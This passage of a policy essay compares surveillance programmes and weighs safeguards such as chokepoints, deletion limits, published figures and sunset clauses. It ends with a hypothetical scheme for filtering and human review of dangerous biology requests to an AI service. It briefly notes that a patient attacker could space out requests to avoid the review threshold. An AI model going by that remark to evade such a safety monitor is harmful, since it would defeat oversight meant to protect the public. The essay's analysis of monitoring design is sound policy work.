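| Attacks on chemical plants | US sites and their staff | About 0.15% of the population | Government | Yes | Congress's auditors | 13 watchlist matches, many security gaps | Lapsed in 2023 |
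| Al-Qaeda | US call records | Most telephone users | NSA | Yes | Oversight board | One suspect, no plot | Ended in 2015, legal power lapsed in 2020 |
| Terrorism and other foreign threats | Messages under section 702 | About 350,000 foreign targets and the people they write to | Intelligence agencies | Yes | Oversight board, until 2025 | Helped in roughly 50 cases | Grew, law lapsed in 2026, collection continues |
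| Drones | Radio signals | Drone users near a site | US police, usually up to 180 days | 2031 | None yet | None published | Grew |
| Engineered pathogens | DNA orders | Laboratories | Suppliers, for eight years | None | Government tests of software | Over 95% of test sequences caught | Grew after an 18-month gap |
| Chinese use of AI chips | Large data-centre customers | A few companies | Data centres and exporters | None known | None known | Too early | Grew |
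| AI misuse | Chats | Most users of the main services | AI companies | None | None | Selected cases | Grew |

Monitoring more people did not reliably produce more benefit. The telephone archive covered the most people and yielded almost nothing, while airport searches covered every passenger and worked. The best evidence of success is for measures against hijackings and home drug laboratories, which were common enough for researchers to count. Anyone judging a measure against rare attacks has to rely on tests and audits instead.

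### Chokepoints before populations

Watching chokepoints has the strongest record of the six safeguards that reformers most often propose. US drug officials temporarily halved amphetamine-related hospital admissions in California by acting against just two chemical suppliers in 1995.

The 2016 lorry attack in Nice happened after Europe had restricted bomb ingredients, which counts against relying on chokepoints. A chokepoint blocks one method of attack, so it protects people best when attackers have few substitutes. Chokepoints are therefore more promising against engineered pathogens than against a chatbot user who already owns a gun and plans a shooting.

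Narrower checks are not always better. Before 1973, American airlines used a behavioural profile that spared most passengers a search, but hijackings fell only after the airlines began searching everyone.

### Secondary uses and deletion

Courts let American airports search everyone partly because the searches were for weapons, and that limit has largely held. This supports barring officials from using monitoring for other purposes. But the CIA's long delay in putting two future hijackers on a watchlist suggests that such a ban shouldn't be too broad, because other agencies needed the names. A workable ban would let officials share warnings about the same kind of threat but not search the data for unrelated offences.

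How well such a ban works depends on how narrowly lawmakers define the original purpose. It would not have stopped police from using the Patriot Act's secret searches in drug cases, because the law allowed that use from the start.

Short deletion limits protect people even if a later government ignores the other rules. German researchers found no measurable fall in the share of crimes solved after a court struck down the country's data retention law, although their test could have missed a small effect. But deleting everything quickly can also protect the people who do the monitoring from scrutiny. OpenAI's first flag came eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so under a 90-day limit nobody could now examine whether the company was right to stay silent. One solution is to delete routine records quickly but keep, under seal, records of the few cases in which reviewers were worried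 and did nothing.

### Published figures and access to secrets

Published figures let outsiders check official descriptions. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence director's office said searches had "slightly increased" from 5,518 in 2024, but the figures show a 34% rise. The number of foreign targets also rose by about a fifth, to 349,823.

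Publishing figures on surveillance may change nothing by itself. The American courts have reported for years that very few secret-search warrants concern terrorism, and Congress has left the power unchanged. A count can also miss important searches, as happened when an FBI tool let agents run searches that nobody recorded. For a report to be useful, outsiders therefore need to check the count, and a decision needs to depend on the result.

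The case for letting auditors see secret results is strong. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board read the classified files on two programmes and found one valuable and the other nearly useless, which the public could not have worked out from the agencies' claims. The surveillance court also had access to secrets, yet it approved the telephone archive for seven years while normally hearing only from the government. An auditor therefore needs independence as well as a security clearance, and the board's loss of its quorum showed that auditors also need protection from dismissal.

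John Ip, a law professor at the University of Auckland, wants New Zealand to create a permanent reviewer of counter-terrorism laws, according to Scoop's *Counterterrorism Watchdog Needed*. He argues that courts must wait for someone to bring a case, which secrecy can prevent, and that temporary inquiries disband before anyone can check whether the government followed their advice. Britain's reviewer sees the same classified information as ministers and can examine a law as a whole. *Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-terrorism Law*, published by the Canadian think tank IRPP, adds that regular reports could keep public attention on unusual powers.

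### How often powers expire

Four measures in the table had expiry dates, and three of those have lapsed. None of the other seven has ended, although officials relaxed some of them. This is limited support for sunset clauses, because eleven well-documented cases are not a representative sample, and agencies have ended programmes outside the table that had no expiry date, such as one that secretly followed air travellers.

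Broader research is much less encouraging. The political scientist John Finn compared several countries' anti-terrorism laws in 2010 and found that they very rarely expired (cited in Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022, *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*). A Federalist Society paper reports that Congress renewed all 16 expiring provisions of the Patriot Act in March 2006 and made 14 permanent. Britain renewed its control orders, which restricted suspects without a trial, every year from 2005 until it replaced them in 2011. Many laws have no expiry date. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, found that only two of Australia's federal anti-terrorism laws had one.

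Canada is the main exception among the older cases. In February 2007, opposition parties defeated a motion to extend two investigative powers, which expired on 1 March, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020). A speaker at a later parliamentary hearing said that terrorism prosecutions had gone ahead without them, according to openparliament.ca's record. Parliament restored the powers in April 2013, days after the Boston Marathon bombing.

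In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, the American law professor Emily Berman (2013) argues that expiry dates make matters worse because they persuade doubtful legislators to pass excessive laws, which later reviews fail to correct. There is some experimental evidence against the first half of this argument. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, showed proposed laws to 1,639 American adults. The laws had no expiry date, a fixed one, or one that depended on an evaluation. Expiry dates did not raise support overall, though they made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws. The laws concerned drug overdoses and public health insurance, and the participants were not legislators under pressure after an attack, so Berman may still be right about counter-terrorism.

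Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues instead that expiry dates improve deliberation, citing the repeated debates over section 702, and that one would almost certainly have narrowed the 2001 law authorising military force against terrorists, which had none. The history of section 702 supports part of this argument, since its supporters had to accept new limits on searches in 2024. But one senator's objection ended the chemical-plant programme, and distrust of a new intelligence official contributed to the lapse of section 702. These recent American lapses did not follow a finding that the powers had failed. An expiry date gives opponents bargaining power whether or not the programme works.

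### What makes a review real

Powers with an expiry date can still be renewed with little scrutiny, as British counter-terrorism law shows. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that four members of the House of Lords, including the minister who proposed the renewal, spoke in a 2003 debate on renewing the power to detain foreign suspects indefinitely. It also reports that 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders. In 2016 a Commons committee spent 32 minutes on the powers that had replaced control orders, and the full House then renewed them for five years without a debate.

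The committee also had poor information. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016) reports that the government had published its latest figures 90 minutes earlier, and that opposition members seemed not to know about them. Nobody told the committee whether the powers worked, even though the original Act had required an independent reviewer to report on them every year. A reviewer therefore does little good if legislators don't have to consider the findings.

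Better-attended votes can still be poorly informed. Canada's parliamentarians made their 2007 decision before committees of both houses had completed a full review of the law, according to IRPP's *Better Late Than Never*. They may have chosen correctly, but they lacked the evidence that the expiry date was supposed to produce. So Finn judges a sunset clause by the quality of the deliberation rather than the number of laws that end.

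Molloy and colleagues recommend that the law state exactly what expires, who reviews it and what the reviewer must examine. An agency has the best data on its own programme but also a reason to present it favourably, so they suggest independent reviewers for sensitive powers. They also warn against reviewing before there is anything to measure. A survey they cite found that 12 American states had abandoned regular sunset reviews because of the expense, lobbying and disappointing results. A few thorough reviews of the most intrusive powers are probably worth more than annual reviews of everything.

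Reviews sometimes do more than their critics expect. In *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016) predicted that an expiry date and a review would have little effect on the Australian security service's powers to question and detain people. In 2020 Parliament abolished the detention power but extended questioning to more kinds of threat.

### Speed

A fast threat may leave no time for safeguards. Vermeule cites an economic model in which a crisis reduces the ideal number of checks on a government. This is a fair argument against requiring permission before every action. The surveillance court, for example, could not quickly approve each of the 350,000 targets under section 702.

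Most of the six safeguards, however, apply after officials have acted. Britain passed its Coronavirus Act in about four days in 2020, with a two-year expiry date and a vote every six months. Scotland passed its own law in a day and limited most of it to 18 months at most. The expiry dates evidently did not prevent a quick response. Even a requirement for prior approval can have an emergency exception, like the one that lets trained American police stop a drone when a life is in danger and report within two hours. The government should then publish how often officials use the exception, which could otherwise become the normal procedure.

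### Modest monitoring now, or harsher monitoring later

Supporters of early monitoring can also appeal to liberty. If a disaster would lead frightened voters to accept mass surveillance, a limited programme that prevents the disaster may leave people with more privacy in the long run. This is a serious argument, and its strength depends on how well the programme works.

Suppose a modest programme imposes one unit of intrusion a year. Without it, there is a 2% yearly chance of a disaster, after which the government would impose 20 units a year for 20 years, or 400 in total. The expected intrusion is then 0.02 × 400 = 8 units a year. A programme that halves the risk reduces this to

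1 + (0.01 × 400) = 5 units

and is clearly worthwhile, even before counting the lives saved. If it cuts the risk by only a tenth, the total is 1 + (0.018 × 400) = 8.2, slightly worse than doing nothing. To break even on intrusion, the programme must cut the risk by an eighth.

The programme may also make the later reaction harsher, because officials would already have the equipment and staff to expand monitoring. If the harsher reaction raises the 400 units to 600, the programme must cut the risk by about 42% to break even. The argument is therefore stronger for a system that is hard to expand, such as DNA screening that compares scrambled sequences, than for a database of everyone's messages.

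There is little direct historical evidence that monitoring can prevent an overreaction by preventing the disaster that would provoke it. The United States already had airport checkpoints and a surveillance court before the September 11 attacks, and a law on dangerous pathogens before the anthrax letters. None of them prevented the attacks or the expansion of surveillance that followed. But this evidence is biased against the argument, because when monitoring prevents a disaster, there is no overreaction for historians to record.

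### If AI raises the worst case

Past attacks may be a poor guide to what AI will make possible. Nobody can estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic from a century of bombings, and if the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny reduction in risk would justify an expensive programme. This is a good reason to act before an attack and accept more false alarms, but not to exempt a programme from testing, because a larger danger would not make BioWatch's unproven air sensors more reliable.

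AI also makes surveillance cheaper. Police once had to choose whom to follow because they had few detectives, but software can now read every message on a service. That shortage limited monitoring even without a law, and written limits will increasingly have to replace it.

### An illustration: dangerous biology requests

In this hypothetical example, an AI service has 100 million users and a model that could help someone with basic laboratory training make a known biological weapon. Scientists who need unrestricted answers use a separate service that verifies their identity.

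Software blocks any answer that would give practical help with a short list of steps in making a dangerous pathogen. It does not block general questions about a disease. A person reads the blocked exchanges only if the same user makes three such requests within 30 days. Suppose the software blocks 50,000 users a year and 1,000 of them reach that threshold, which is one in 100,000 of all users. If two reviewers each spend an hour on every case, the work takes 2,000 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time job. A patient attacker could spread out the requests to avoid review, but the software would still block the answers.

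The company saves the blocked exchanges and stores the user's identity separately. It does not copy the rest of the user's history, and it may not use the saved material for advertising, training models or enforcing unrelated rules.

A biologist at the company reads the exchanges without the user's name. If the biologist is worried, a second reviewer employed by an independent body must agree before the company identifies the user and contacts the police. In an emergency, the company can report the user immediately, and the independent reviewer checks the decision within 48 hours. Users who lose their accounts can appeal to the same body.

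The company deletes records of single blocks after 30 days and cleared cases after 90. It keeps police referrals until the case ends. If either reviewer was worried but the company did not call the police, it keeps the exchanges under seal for two years so that the independent body or a court can examine the decision. A permanent log records each decision but not the conversation or the user's identity. A court could still order the company to keep data longer, as one did with OpenAI in 2025.

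Every six months the company publishes how many users it blocked, how many conversations staff read, how many users it reported to the police and how many appeals succeeded. Independent testers send the monitoring software 200 disguised dangerous requests and 2,000 ordinary biology questions. If the software catches 160 of the dangerous requests, its detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The company sets no target for the number of real attackers caught, because in most years that number should be zero.

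The human review expires after 18 months unless a majority of the independent body votes to renew it and publishes its reasons. It ends early if a trial shows that novices using the best freely downloadable model do about as well in the laboratory as novices using this model without its blocks. In that case, anyone stopped by the monitoring could get similar help from the downloadable model.

Such a trial must be large enough to rule out a meaningful difference. The 2025 trial of novices, with 153 participants, was too small. To rule out an advantage of more than 25% if there is truly none, a trial of the same design would need roughly 1,200 people. That would be expensive, but governments could split the cost among several AI companies. Once the trial had met this standard, the company would stop reading conversations and delete the ones it held, except those the police or a court still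 needed. It could still block dangerous answers automatically, because nobody has to read them.
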